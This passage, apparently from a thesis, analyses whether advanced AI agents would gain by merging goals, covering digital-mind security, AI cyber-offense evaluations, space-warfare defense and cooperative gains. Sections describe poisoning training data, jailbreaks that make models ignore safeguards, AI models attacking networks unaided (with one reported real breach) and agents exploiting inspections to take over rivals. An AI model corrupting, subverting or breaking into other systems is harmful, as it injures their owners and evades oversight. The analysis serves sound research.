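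Heterogeneity costs apply less directly to merging agents. Scots who opposed the 1707 union still opposed it afterward and could resist. A full merger of agents leaves nobody with the old goals, so the successor faces no internal opposition or risk of civil war. In Spolaore's model, this would prevent the costs of disagreement from rising by half.

Merged agents may also give up less by compromising than citizens do. Citizens of one country have to share a foreign policy, but a successor that serves a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer can use separate resources for each. Compromise would be harder for agents that care about the same indivisible thing, so similarity between agents isn't always helpful. Spolaore reports that his research with Romain Wacziarg found that closely related populations are more likely to go to war with each other. They attribute this to such populations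 interacting more and caring about more of the same issues.

States that unite can also separate later, an option that a full merger of agents would destroy. In the earlier table, the number of countries rises from two to four as the danger falls from 80% to 20%. People who united in a dangerous period can divide in a safer one and get governments closer to their own preferences. A successor with merged goals would have no wish to split, even if its parents would have preferred to separate once the danger had passed. The parents would need to count this loss against merging, and it would be greatest for agents that expect defense to improve.

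## Whether digital minds can protect themselves from rivals

Whoever controls the computer that runs a digital mind can read the mind, copy it or rewrite its goals. A software agent that loses a conflict may therefore leave nobody behind who wants the same things, whereas a defeated country still contains people who want what they wanted before and can resist the victor or rebel later. Agents whose minds are hard to break into can live side by side using few resources for protection. They need much more protection when break-ins are easy, so a merger that ended the danger would save them more.

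### Four kinds of attack

An attacker who gains control of the hardware or code that a mind runs on can shut the mind down or put it to work for new goals. A captured mind might keep nearly all of its value, and in the models of armed peace, a prize that valuable can lead to war even when defense has a large advantage. The defenses are software with few flaws, hardware under the owner's physical control, and barriers that stop a break-in from spreading between parts of a system.

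Stealing a digital mind means copying it, so the victim keeps running and may never notice. The thief gets whatever the mind knows and can do, and can question the copy to learn the worst terms the original would accept. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100, and each would settle for 40. If A had stolen a copy of B, A could offer B exactly 40 and keep 60. Encryption and slow connections both protect against theft. Copying a one-terabyte mind over a link that carries a kilobyte per second would take about 32 years.

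Corruption means tampering with a mind's memories or with the data it learns from. The victim carries on as if nothing had happened but serves the attacker's ends, at least in some situations. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in October 2025 that corrupting an AI model's training data may be easier than experts had believed. A mind can record where its data came from and compare itself with old copies, but a copy that already contains the damage is no help.

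A rival can attack a digital mind without breaking into it, by sending an ordinary message that persuades it to accept a bad deal, believe a false warning or, at worst, adopt new goals. Encryption can't prevent this because the mind chose to open the channel. To protect itself, the mind has to check what it reads, limit how much it reads, or stop reading. Theft makes persuasion more dangerous because a rival with a stolen copy of the mind can study how it responds.

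### What proofs and copies can do

The case for strong defense begins with the fact that a program is finite. Through formal verification, engineers can write an exact specification of what the program should do and prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. The proof ruled out classes of error such as crashes and illegal uses of memory, and the team found more than 140 bugs that testing had missed. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. All these guarantees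 depend on assumptions, which in the original proof included the correctness of the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code. The later proofs about secrecy don't cover what a program could infer from how long operations take.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this approach on real vehicles in its HACMS program (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). Engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter around seL4 and other verified parts. Professional attackers then had six weeks to take control of it, starting from inside one part of its computer system, and they failed. Much of the helicopter's software was unverified, but the verified code kept that software away from the flight controls.

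A digital mind could use the same design. Even if nobody could verify the whole mind, a proof might guarantee that the part that reads a rival's messages can't alter the part that stores the mind's own goals. The obstacle is the amount of work. The proof of seL4 and the tools for it took roughly 20 person-years, and at that rate ten million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years. Agents that could write proofs themselves might be able to do that much work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that AI may let some well-equipped companies verify all of their software.

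A digital mind can survive attacks that would kill a person by keeping copies of itself. Suppose it keeps ten isolated copies, each with a 10% chance of falling to an attack. If the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. But identical copies have identical flaws. If there is a 1% chance that the attacker knows a flaw that would defeat every copy, the chance of losing all ten is about 1%. The mind would be safer running its copies on different hardware and software.

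Defenders already use AI to find and fix software flaws. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes two government pilot schemes in which advanced AI helped identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly's *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats* quotes the UK security minister as saying that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found critical flaws that people and automated tools had missed for over two decades. Google used AI to catch a bug in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version reached the public. But a count of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain, and an attacker with the same model could have found the old ones too.

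### What remains exposed

A proof protects only against dangers that somebody wrote into the specification, and only if its assumptions hold. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could leak data between programs that the software kept apart. An agent that can't make its own chips also depends on whoever does, and may have no reliable way to check that nothing extra was added to them.

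Minds that learn from data raise a deeper problem. Engineers can specify a kernel because they designed it for a definite job, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "never let a rival talk you into a bad deal", since the same message may be a bargain or a swindle depending on facts outside the computer. Separating the part of the mind that reads messages from the part that makes decisions helps only up to a point, because the second part must eventually act on what the first reports, and a report can mislead it just as the original message could.

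Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger from emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of human brains, depends heavily on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. An emulation needs computing time to think, much as people need land and food to live. Emulations are comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but their arrival is more likely to destabilize world politics if computing time is easy to steal.

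Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing brain emulation technology would make it safer if computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They lean tentatively toward the first possibility. They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would exist at the start. But this would make security harder, because nobody can fully specify a mind that nobody understands.

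### What AI attackers can do now

AISI builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI models can get in attacking them without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. No model had completed it before the tests described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported further results a month later, and AISI published results from a much harder network, Zero Energy, in December.

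| Results published | Simulated network | Protection | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | No active defense | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | No active defense | Newer version of the same model: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | No active defense | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
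| December 2026 | Zero Energy | Hardened, with automated protection | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

AISI did not plant any route into Zero Energy, so the successful models had to find their own. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

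The network was still easier to attack than a well-defended real one, because nobody was monitoring it, AISI had turned off a standard Windows protection, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But it also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. AI agents have already done damage outside simulations. ITPro reports that OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

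Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports a more reassuring result. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on tasks that test evasion, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51%. If evasion improves more slowly than other skills, constant monitoring may become one of the defender's best tools.

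Slow patching is widespread. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. The NCSC now advises fixing flaws within hours. Many companies have apparently invested little in security because they didn't expect an attack, and until recently there were too few skilled attackers to target most of them.

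*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that favor attackers and nine that favor defenders. Two of them seem to conflict, since one says that attackers need only one success and the other says that they must get through every layer of defense. Both can be true. For example, if a system has five layers and each independently stops half of all attacks, only one attack in 32 gets through, but an attacker that can try 100 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once if the defender learns nothing from the failures. A defender that detects and responds to each attempt can keep the attacker's overall chance of success close to one in 32.

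Lohn works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose summary of his analysis concludes that AI won't simply favor attackers or defenders. Defenders could gain more than attackers because they can slow attacks and make them harder, but only if AI does their work reliably and they keep up with new discoveries.

These results are weak evidence of where the balance between offense and defense will settle for mature agents. They come from tests of AI attackers on networks that people designed, mostly with nobody defending them. They may also understate what the attackers can do. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that performance kept rising with the computing power they could use, with no sign of leveling off. Mature agents could redesign their hardware and software from scratch, and their rivals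 could improve just as much. The results do show how quickly a judgment about security can go out of date. Only eight months passed between the first completed attack on an undefended network and repeated success against a hardened one.

### Persuading people and persuading machines

The most thorough recent evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI models with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional fundraisers. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. AI shifted their views by about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, compared with about 8 points for elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

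The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message on average and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders had made things up.

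The effect also extended to money, at least in small amounts. Participants in the fourth experiment could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

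Every participant was human, and a digital mind would have defenses that people lack. It could check all 37 claims before replying. It could also have a temporary copy read the message and give a one-line recommendation, then delete the copy. If volume is what persuades, a strict limit on message length would help, but it would also shut out honest partners with complicated proposals.

Digital minds may also have weaknesses that people lack. In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to generate "jailbreaks" (messages that get an AI model to ignore its safeguards) that works even against the best-defended systems. Current models can therefore be much easier to subvert than to persuade by argument. No one knows whether this weakness is temporary or common to all minds that learn from data, and the security of any agent that trades with rivals depends heavily on the answer.

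### The inspection dilemma

Insecurity raises the gain from merging but also makes a merger more dangerous to arrange. Even agents that build a new successor must search each other's computers for hidden copies. The search could reveal flaws that let one side take over the other before the merger is complete.

This risk can prevent a deal. In the earlier example, armed peace was worth 900 to each of two agents, and an equal merger 1,000. Suppose that only B is skilled enough to exploit what it learns, and A thinks there is a 15% chance that B will use the inspection to take everything. An equal merger is then worth only 850 to A, less than armed peace. B can solve this by offering A more weight in the merger. To match armed peace, A needs a share worth 900/0.85, or about 1,059, which leaves an honest B with 941, still more than armed peace.

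If A puts the risk at 20%, it needs 1,125. An honest B would then get only 875, so it would rather stay separate. A dishonest B would accept because it doesn't intend to keep the deal, so a generous offer would itself be a reason for suspicion. In this example, honest agents can reach a deal only if A puts the risk below about 18%.

When minds are harder to protect, armed peace is worth less, so agents can accept more risk to reach an agreement. If protection had used up enough resources to leave each agent with 600 under armed peace, honest agents could still agree at any risk up to 57%. But an inspection is also more likely to expose a fatal flaw in minds that are that hard to protect.

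A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an agent could use one to prove to a rival that its code has some property while keeping the code secret. This works only for properties that the agents can state exactly, and minds are hard to specify that precisely. The agents could also build a sealed inspector that examines both of them, reports only "yes" or "no", and is then destroyed, but they would have to trust its hardware as well as its design.

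A merger creates a further risk if other rivals remain. CSET warns that AI systems could gather too much information or control in one high-risk target, and a successor that holds everything its parents owned could be such a target. A single flaw is unlikely to expose two separate minds with different designs. The successor could protect itself by running varied copies, but all would have to keep the same goals, so an error in those goals would affect every copy.

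### The price of isolation

An agent can avoid many of these dangers by reading nothing from its rivals and staying off any network they can reach. If many agents did this and could also defend their hardware, a plurality might last even if every mind was easy to corrupt. The price is the loss of trade. Suppose an agent earns 50 per period in isolation and 60 if it trades, but reading its partners' messages carries a risk h each period that a rival takes over its mind for good. If the interest rate is r, the two choices are worth about

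Isolation: 50 / r

Trade: 60 / (r + h)

Trade is better only if h, the risk per period, is less than a fifth of r, the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5%, the agent can accept a risk of up to 1% per period, but at 0.1% it can accept only 0.02%. Very patient agents have low interest rates, so they have the most reason to stop reading what others send them, though they may also gain the most from ending an arms race.

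How much an agent loses by isolating itself depends on what it would trade. An order for a ton of iron fits into a short message with a fixed format, which verified software could check completely. An agent that buys scientific ideas or software has to take in something long and unpredictable. Cautious agents could therefore keep most of their trade in raw materials but would give up most of their trade in knowledge. They would also find it hard to negotiate a merger, because the design of a successor would be an extremely long and unpredictable message.

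## Distance and defense in space

An agent that reads nothing from its rivals can still lose everything to a physical attack, unless the attackers are too far away to do much harm. If distance protects agents in this way, those around different stars have little to fear from each other and would save little by merging.

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between a civilization in the Milky Way and one in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Each uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has every technology that known physics allows, which excludes travel faster than light. Millidge, who warns that he is not a physicist, concludes that a well-prepared defender would need far less energy than its attacker, so conquest would take more resources than it yielded. Rob Wiblin presented this analysis in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit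 that gives career advice, and concluded that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it.

### Lasers and moving targets

Millidge's first weapon is a laser. It gives no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the attack itself. He supposes that the attacker combines 10³⁵ watts from stars all over its galaxy. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in a thousandth of a second. (Millidge puts it at 10 microseconds, which is an arithmetic slip.)

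Beams spread as they travel, however. Light of wavelength λ from an aperture of width D covers a spot with a radius of about

1.22 × λ × distance / D

At Andromeda's distance, a 500-nanometer beam from a 1-kilometer aperture spreads to a radius of roughly 100 times the Earth–Sun distance. Millidge wants a spot a few hundred kilometers across and thinks apertures thousands of kilometers wide would be enough. By the same calculation, a spot with a radius of 300 kilometers needs an aperture about a third as wide as the Earth–Sun distance. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique, correctly objects that he underestimates the spreading, but it gives an aperture thousands of times wider than its own formula requires.

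Even a poorly focused beam would burn anything on a predictable orbit, such as a planet or a ring of solar collectors. With 1-kilometer apertures, a beam of 10³⁵ watts would still be about 100,000 times as bright as sunlight on Earth across its entire spot.

The defender's best protection is to move. The attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Millidge therefore expects a cautious civilization to leave its planets and spread across billions of habitats that change course at random. The attacker then has to burn the whole area where a habitat might be. Vaporizing an iron shield one meter thick takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ joules per square meter, and multiplying this by the area gives a rough estimate of the energy needed to destroy one habitat.

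| Random change in the habitat's speed | How far it could be from its predicted position | Time needed to burn that whole area at 10³⁵ watts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 meter per second | 1,050 Earth–Sun distances | 14 hours |
| 10 meters per second | 10,500 Earth–Sun distances | 59 days |
| 1 kilometer per second | 17 light-years | 1,600 years |

A habitat that drifts at walking pace is therefore not safe from an attacker with this much power. At 1 kilometer per second, which today's rockets easily exceed, destroying a single habitat takes 1,600 years. Burning the entire disc of the Milky Way, seen face on, would take about 14 billion years. The galaxy's stars give off closer to 10³⁷ watts than 10³⁵, so an attacker that used all of their light could finish a hundred times faster, but the defender would still have 140 million years to rebuild.

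### Projectiles and warning time

Millidge's second weapon is a projectile moving at nearly the speed of light. It can carry sensors and thrusters, so it can choose its target in the last stretch of its flight, when its information is fresh. Its kinetic energy is

(γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

At 90% of the speed of light (γ = 2.29), a one-kilogram object has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules of kinetic energy, as much as a 28-megaton bomb releases.

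Light from a launch reaches the defender before the attack does. If the defender sees the launch, its warning time in years is the distance in light-years times (c/v − 1), where c is the speed of light and v is the speed of the attack.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per kilogram | Warning from Andromeda | Warning from the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 megatons | 2.5 million years | 4.2 years |
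| 90% | 28 megatons | 278,000 years | 5.6 months |
| 99% | 131 megatons | 25,000 years | 15.5 days |
| 99.9% | 460 megatons | 2,500 years | 37 hours |

These are the longest warnings a defender could get. Millidge thinks an attacker could probably hide its launches among its other industry, but that a fast, solid object would stand out in the emptiness between galaxies. Once a defender has found a projectile, it can use a laser to blind the sensors and boil off some of the surface, which pushes the projectile off course. The critique argues that a small push isn't enough, and estimates that deflecting a projectile of a billion kilograms would take 10²⁰ joules. But at 90% of light speed, that projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so deflecting it would still take only a millionth as much energy as launching it.

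The number of projectiles is a bigger problem for the defender than energy. Millidge allows for attacks with trillions or quintillions of projectiles. If each weighed one kilogram, the attacker could launch a quintillion at 90% of light speed with about one second of its output. Millidge thinks the lasers around one star might handle up to thousands of projectiles per second. If each star's lasers stopped 1,000 per second, the lasers of 100 billion stars would need nearly three hours to stop a quintillion. They would fail if most of the projectiles reached a few targets at once. The defender therefore needs enough lasers and sensors near everything it wants to protect. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that a defender be able to cover every point. Dispersal also helps, because each hit destroys only one habitat.

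### Invasion, and the race to be first

An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. To stop from 90% of light speed using exhaust that moves at 10% of light speed, it must start braking with about 2.5 million tons of ship and fuel for every ton that comes to rest. A fleet cruising at 10% of light speed would need only 2.7 tons, but would take 25 million years to arrive. The exhaust also points toward the defender, and Millidge expects it to be visible for thousands of years. The critique points out that a magnetic sail could brake against the thin gas between galaxies without using fuel. Millidge had already considered such sails and argues that the drag would make them glow.

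Any attackers that survived would face a defender with all of its industry nearby. A small self-replicating probe that landed unnoticed might do better, since it could build an army inside the defender's galaxy. Wiblin calls this the attacker's ideal. Because of this threat, the defender can never stop searching its own territory.

If these defenses work, even a paperclip maximizer would make more paperclips by staying home than by invading its neighbors. Millidge makes exceptions for an attacker that hates its rival enough to accept the losses and for a defender too young to have dispersed.

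But if the first settler keeps what it takes, speed becomes very valuable. A probe that crosses 100,000 light-years at 99% of light speed arrives about 900 years after one that travels at 99.9%, and the faster probe needs 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. Two agents that never attacked each other could still waste much of their early wealth trying to arrive first. They would avoid this waste if they agreed before leaving who gets which stars.

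### How much a strong defense costs

In Millidge's galaxy, habitats on random orbits are safer than collectors around a star, but they use energy less efficiently. As with spending on arms, two agents could avoid this loss by merging if neither had other rivals to fear.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) expected attackers to win wars between star systems, arguing that destructive technology has always been more powerful than defensive technology. He now thinks defenders have the advantage, and guesses that a star system could resist another's all-out attack with about a fifth of the attacker's energy, or perhaps a twentieth.

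If every system permanently set aside a fifth of its energy for defense, merging could save up to 20% of all energy. But deterring an attack takes fewer resources than being sure of defeating one. In the earlier worked example, a five-to-one advantage for the defender corresponds to m = 0.2, where each side needs to spend only about 2% of its income.

*Colder Wars*, an essay by gwern, poses a stronger challenge by arguing that space favors a first strike. An attack can come from any direction, and a target may see it only shortly before it hits. Breaking up an incoming moon doesn't help, because the pieces keep moving at the same speed. The essay accepts that telescopes linked to a giant laser would beat any plausible fleet of ships, but argues that a large asteroid could carry its own lasers, which would only have to hold out until impact.

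Early detection weakens this argument. To make a body moving at half the speed of light miss the Earth, a defender has to shift its path by about 6,400 kilometers. That takes a sideways push of 10 centimeters per second when the body is a light-year away, but nearly 900 meters per second when it is a light-hour away. Gwern considers attacks on planets, while Millidge considers a defender that has abandoned them, so both could be right about different stages of the same civilization. Wiblin accepts that humanity is in the vulnerable stage now, with almost everything it has on one planet whose orbit is predictable far into the future.

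*Colder Wars* also casts doubt on deterrence. A potential victim might keep a fleet hidden in deep space to retaliate, but the fleet would need to know whom to attack. If A steals a comet from B's system and throws it at C, the wreckage would implicate B. Large telescopes might detect the theft, but only after its light reached them.

The anonymous critique also argues that dispersed habitats can't hide, because they give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones. That heat is little use for aiming lasers, which have to rely on information millions of years out of date, but it helps projectiles that choose their targets at close range. The critique further objects that Millidge assumes two equal sides. An attacker a thousand times richer than its victim could lose more in every exchange and still win, and there is no obvious reason for civilizations to mature at the same time.

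Distance offers no protection against persuasion or corrupted data. A message from Andromeda travels at the speed of light, and its argument is as persuasive on arrival as it was when sent.

### Inside one solar system

Most of the protection disappears at short range. The next table assumes a 1-kilometer aperture and a target that changes its speed by 1 meter per second just after the light that the attacker sees leaves the target.

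| Distance | Radius of the laser spot | How far the target moves before the beam arrives | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Sun | 91 meters | 1 kilometer | 55 seconds |
| Nearest star | 24,000 kilometers | 265,000 kilometers | 5.6 months |
| Andromeda | 14 billion kilometers | 160 billion kilometers | 278,000 years |

The target moves about 11 times the spot's radius in every row, so by that measure distance doesn't make dodging more effective. But the energy needed to cover the whole area grows with the square of the distance. An attacker in Andromeda would need 14 hours of a galaxy's power to destroy this target behind a meter of iron. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the attacker would need about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a billionth of a second.

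Peaceful equipment can be dangerous at this range. The proposed DE-STAR laser arrays would push spacecraft, and the largest would be hundreds of kilometers or more on each side. Centauri Dreams' *Beamed Propulsion and Planetary Security* (2024) describes Hibberd's calculations of how far arrays of different sizes would have to be from Earth for the planet to be safe. These arrays would pose the same problem as the spacecraft laser in the earlier treaty example.

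Dispersal still helps defenders to some extent. An article in Inkstick argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance near Earth toward defense. Shooting down one satellite barely weakens the network.

Stone describes three stages in which someone could win control of the long-term future: contests for the Earth, the Sun's energy and the galaxy. He guesses that the first has about a 70% chance of deciding the outcome and the second about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the third. The second contest is over a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines powered by the first collectors would mine asteroids to build more, so the swarm would grow exponentially. Stone estimates that a project with a four-year lead would have about 80 times as much collecting area when its rival began. If the leader had started with $500 million,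 the rival would need $40 billion to catch up.

One of Stone's readers replied that no rival with the same technology would wait four years. Growth by a factor of 80 in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months, so a leader with a one-month head start would be only about 10% larger. If the contestants are that close in size, neither can count on an easy victory, and each is well within range of the other's lasers. A merger may therefore save the most in the second of Stone's three stages.

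### Whether more settlers mean more danger

Stone argued in a 2025 essay that spreading out would eventually destroy everyone, even if ordinary attacks fail. If each settled star system had a one-in-a-million chance of ever releasing something that destroys the whole galaxy, the chance that none of a billion independent systems would do so is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or effectively zero. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end terrible suffering somewhere in the galaxy.

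The argument depends on whether such a weapon can exist. If none can, a billion settlers would be as safe as one. Stone's most extreme candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. He gives it a 50% chance of being possible. He is sure that self-replicating weapons are possible, but puts the chance that they could end a galactic civilization at 75%. One of his critics thinks self-replicating weapons can be defended against and doubts that most of the other dangers on Stone's list are physically possible.

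Another reader answered that probes flying apart in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would soon be safe from any disaster. Speed alone would not protect them, because a bubble of vacuum decay that started a million light-years behind a probe moving at 99% of light speed would catch it after 100 million years. The expansion of the universe offers better protection, because it carries distant galaxies out of reach of anything that travels at light speed. The same reader expects the expansion to cut off our group of galaxies from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years.

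If Stone is right, Millidge's conclusion fails in the case that matters most, and putting every settler under common control could be worth nearly everything they have. A merger between two agents would not bring that benefit, since all the others would still pose a danger. Stone wants a system of government that spreads with the settlers or ahead of them, can't be overthrown and watches for every route to disaster. He admits that this sounds authoritarian. In a 2026 follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, he grants that the first essay left the solutions very open.

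### What delay does to a merged agent

The thumbtack-making AI in Scott Alexander's example of a merger comes from Andromeda. If it stayed there, an offer and a reply would take 5 million years, and anything each side learned about the other's construction work would be 2.5 million years old. The two could send machines to build a successor at a meeting point between the galaxies, but neither could check from home that the other had handed over its resources. If Millidge is right, they would also have little reason to merge.

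Delay also weakens a merged agent's control over itself. A message to the nearest star takes 4.2 years. A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human one would experience that as 4,200 years, and waiting for a reply would double it. To the same mind, a signal to the other side of the Earth would seem to take about a minute, and one from the Earth to the Sun nearly six days. A merged agent could run a planet as a single mind, but around other stars it would have to act through parts that it couldn't direct in time.

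Even while those parts wanted the same things, they would make mistakes that a single mind would avoid. If two outposts saw a third in trouble, both might send help when help from one was enough, or each might leave it to the other. Rules agreed in advance would prevent many such errors, and parts with the same design could predict one another fairly well.

Agents with different goals might also cooperate to some extent just by predicting each other. Stone's critic asks whether "acausal trade", in which each side does its part because it expects the other to reason the same way, could make up for the lack of communication. Oesterheld's work on cooperation between distant civilizations explores this. If it works, the agents would gain some of the benefits of a merger without communicating, but neither could check that the other had done its part.

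The greater danger is that distant parts come to want different things, which over very long periods could split a merged agent into many again. Suppose it has a billion outposts, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of drifting to new goals. On average, one outpost will defect every century, and about 10,000 will have defected after a million years. If defense is as strong as Millidge thinks, the other outposts can't easily remove the defectors. Multiple copies can protect a written goal, but they help less when each outpost has to interpret the goal in new circumstances.

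### Deals before departure

Stone wants to ban interstellar travel until a system of government is ready to accompany it. Two agents that share a solar system have a similar reason to settle their differences before they spread. While they are neighbors, each can destroy much of what the other has. After they disperse, they have less to fear from each other, but strong defenses also let an agent keep any stars it took beyond those it was promised.

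Suppose the race to leave the solar system has a 10% chance of ending in a war that destroys both agents. A deal that removes this danger is worth 10% of everything they would later own, however safe they would be after spreading out. A merger with a 2% risk of producing a worthless successor still gains them 8%. A treaty that divides the stars between them gains the full 10% if both sides are sure to keep it.

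Agents that expect to hold their stars for a billion years can take a century to negotiate, since that is only a ten-millionth of the time. But either side could use the century to pull ahead, and a handover would still be dangerous as long as attack is easy.

Talks can continue after an early launch. A ship travelling at 10% of light speed takes 42 years to reach the nearest star, and one at 50% takes 8.4, so the faster ship could leave 33 years later and still arrive first. Stone suggests that later missions could catch up with early settlers and invite them to join the common system, although he dislikes the idea.

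The two agents could also choose something much more limited than merging their goals. They could inspect each other's probes before launch, or build all the probes jointly, so that none would settle on the wrong side of an agreed line. Each probe would then enforce the treaty where no message could arrive in time, and each agent would keep its own goals on its own side. Each probe would be a copy of the narrow enforcer in the earlier treaty examples. A flaw in the design would spread to every star, and the defenses that kept rivals out could also keep out anyone who came to repair it.

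## Gains from merging that do not come from avoiding conflict

Two agents that had no reason to fear each other might still do better as one. They could avoid inventing the same things twice, or pay for a project that neither could afford alone. The thesis treats such gains as small next to the savings on arms and war. One way to test this is to estimate each gain and subtract what the two could get from a contract, because only the rest is a reason to merge.

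### Three small cases

Suppose A and B split 100 units of resources evenly, and each agent's utility is the number of units that serve its own goal. A merged agent would have the same 100 units and could give more to one goal only by taking from the other, so merging couldn't give both agents more than the 50 they already have.

This changes a little if the units differ. Suppose A cares only about units close to home, B doesn't mind where they are, and each holds 25 near and 25 far. If A trades its far units for B's near ones, A goes from 25 units it values to 50, while B still has 50. A could then give B something extra and both would gain. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, predicts that differences over location, timing and risk will remain reasons for trade even among very advanced societies. The agents can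 get this gain through a single exchange, without merging.

Suppose A and B could build a telescope that costs 40 and would be worth 30 to each. Neither would build it alone, because the builder would lose 10. Together they would gain 60 − 40 = 20. A merged agent would build it, but so would two separate agents that each agreed to pay 20 if the other did. Economists call this an assurance contract. Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, studied a version in which contributing is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. An organizer could achieve this by promising to pay A 1 if A signs and B does not. A would then gain 10 by signing if B signed and 1 if B didn't, and the same offer would persuade B.

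The gains are larger when the agents' goals fit together. Suppose one unit can serve both agents at once, at 80% of its efficiency when serving only one. If all 100 units go to this double use, each agent gets 80 instead of 50. A successor that gave the goals equal weight would choose this immediately. A contract could specify the same thing, but it would need enforcement. If A puts its 50 units to the double use, B gets 40 from them. B can then add 40 by doing the same, or 50 by serving only itself. If B serves only itself, it ends up with 90 and A with 40. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither agent has weapons, and they could solve it with the same enforcers and readable programs that might keep a peace treaty.

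In one respect, the contract is easier to write than the merger. If A owns 90 of the units and B owns 10, A won't agree to convert everything, because it would get 80 instead of 90. But they could agree to put 30 units to the double use and leave the other 70 to A, giving A 94 and B 24. A successor that maximized a weighted sum would never prefer that mixture to both extremes. It would convert everything if A's weight was below 80%, and serve only A if the weight was higher. To get the same result on average, the agents would need a lottery between the extremes.

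How often one use of resources can serve both sides depends on their goals. Forethought's essay gives the example of one group that values only bliss and another that values mainly wisdom. The two might agree to create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. The essay says large gains are unlikely when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship serves both gods.

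The number of agents also limits these gains. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* points out that two agents with linear utility can only double what they get, even if they find a use of resources that is nearly ideal for both. A hundredfold gain would require 100 agents with different goals and one use that is almost ideal for all of them.

### Economies of scale

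Dai (2019) argues for a much larger gain in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Many industries have high fixed costs, or products that become more useful as more people use them, so larger producers should be more efficient. Copies of a single AI would all want the same thing, so Dai expects them to avoid most of the coordination costs that limit the size of companies. Judging only by output, he sees no reason why one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. His argument would apply equally to a merged agent whose parts all served the same compromise.

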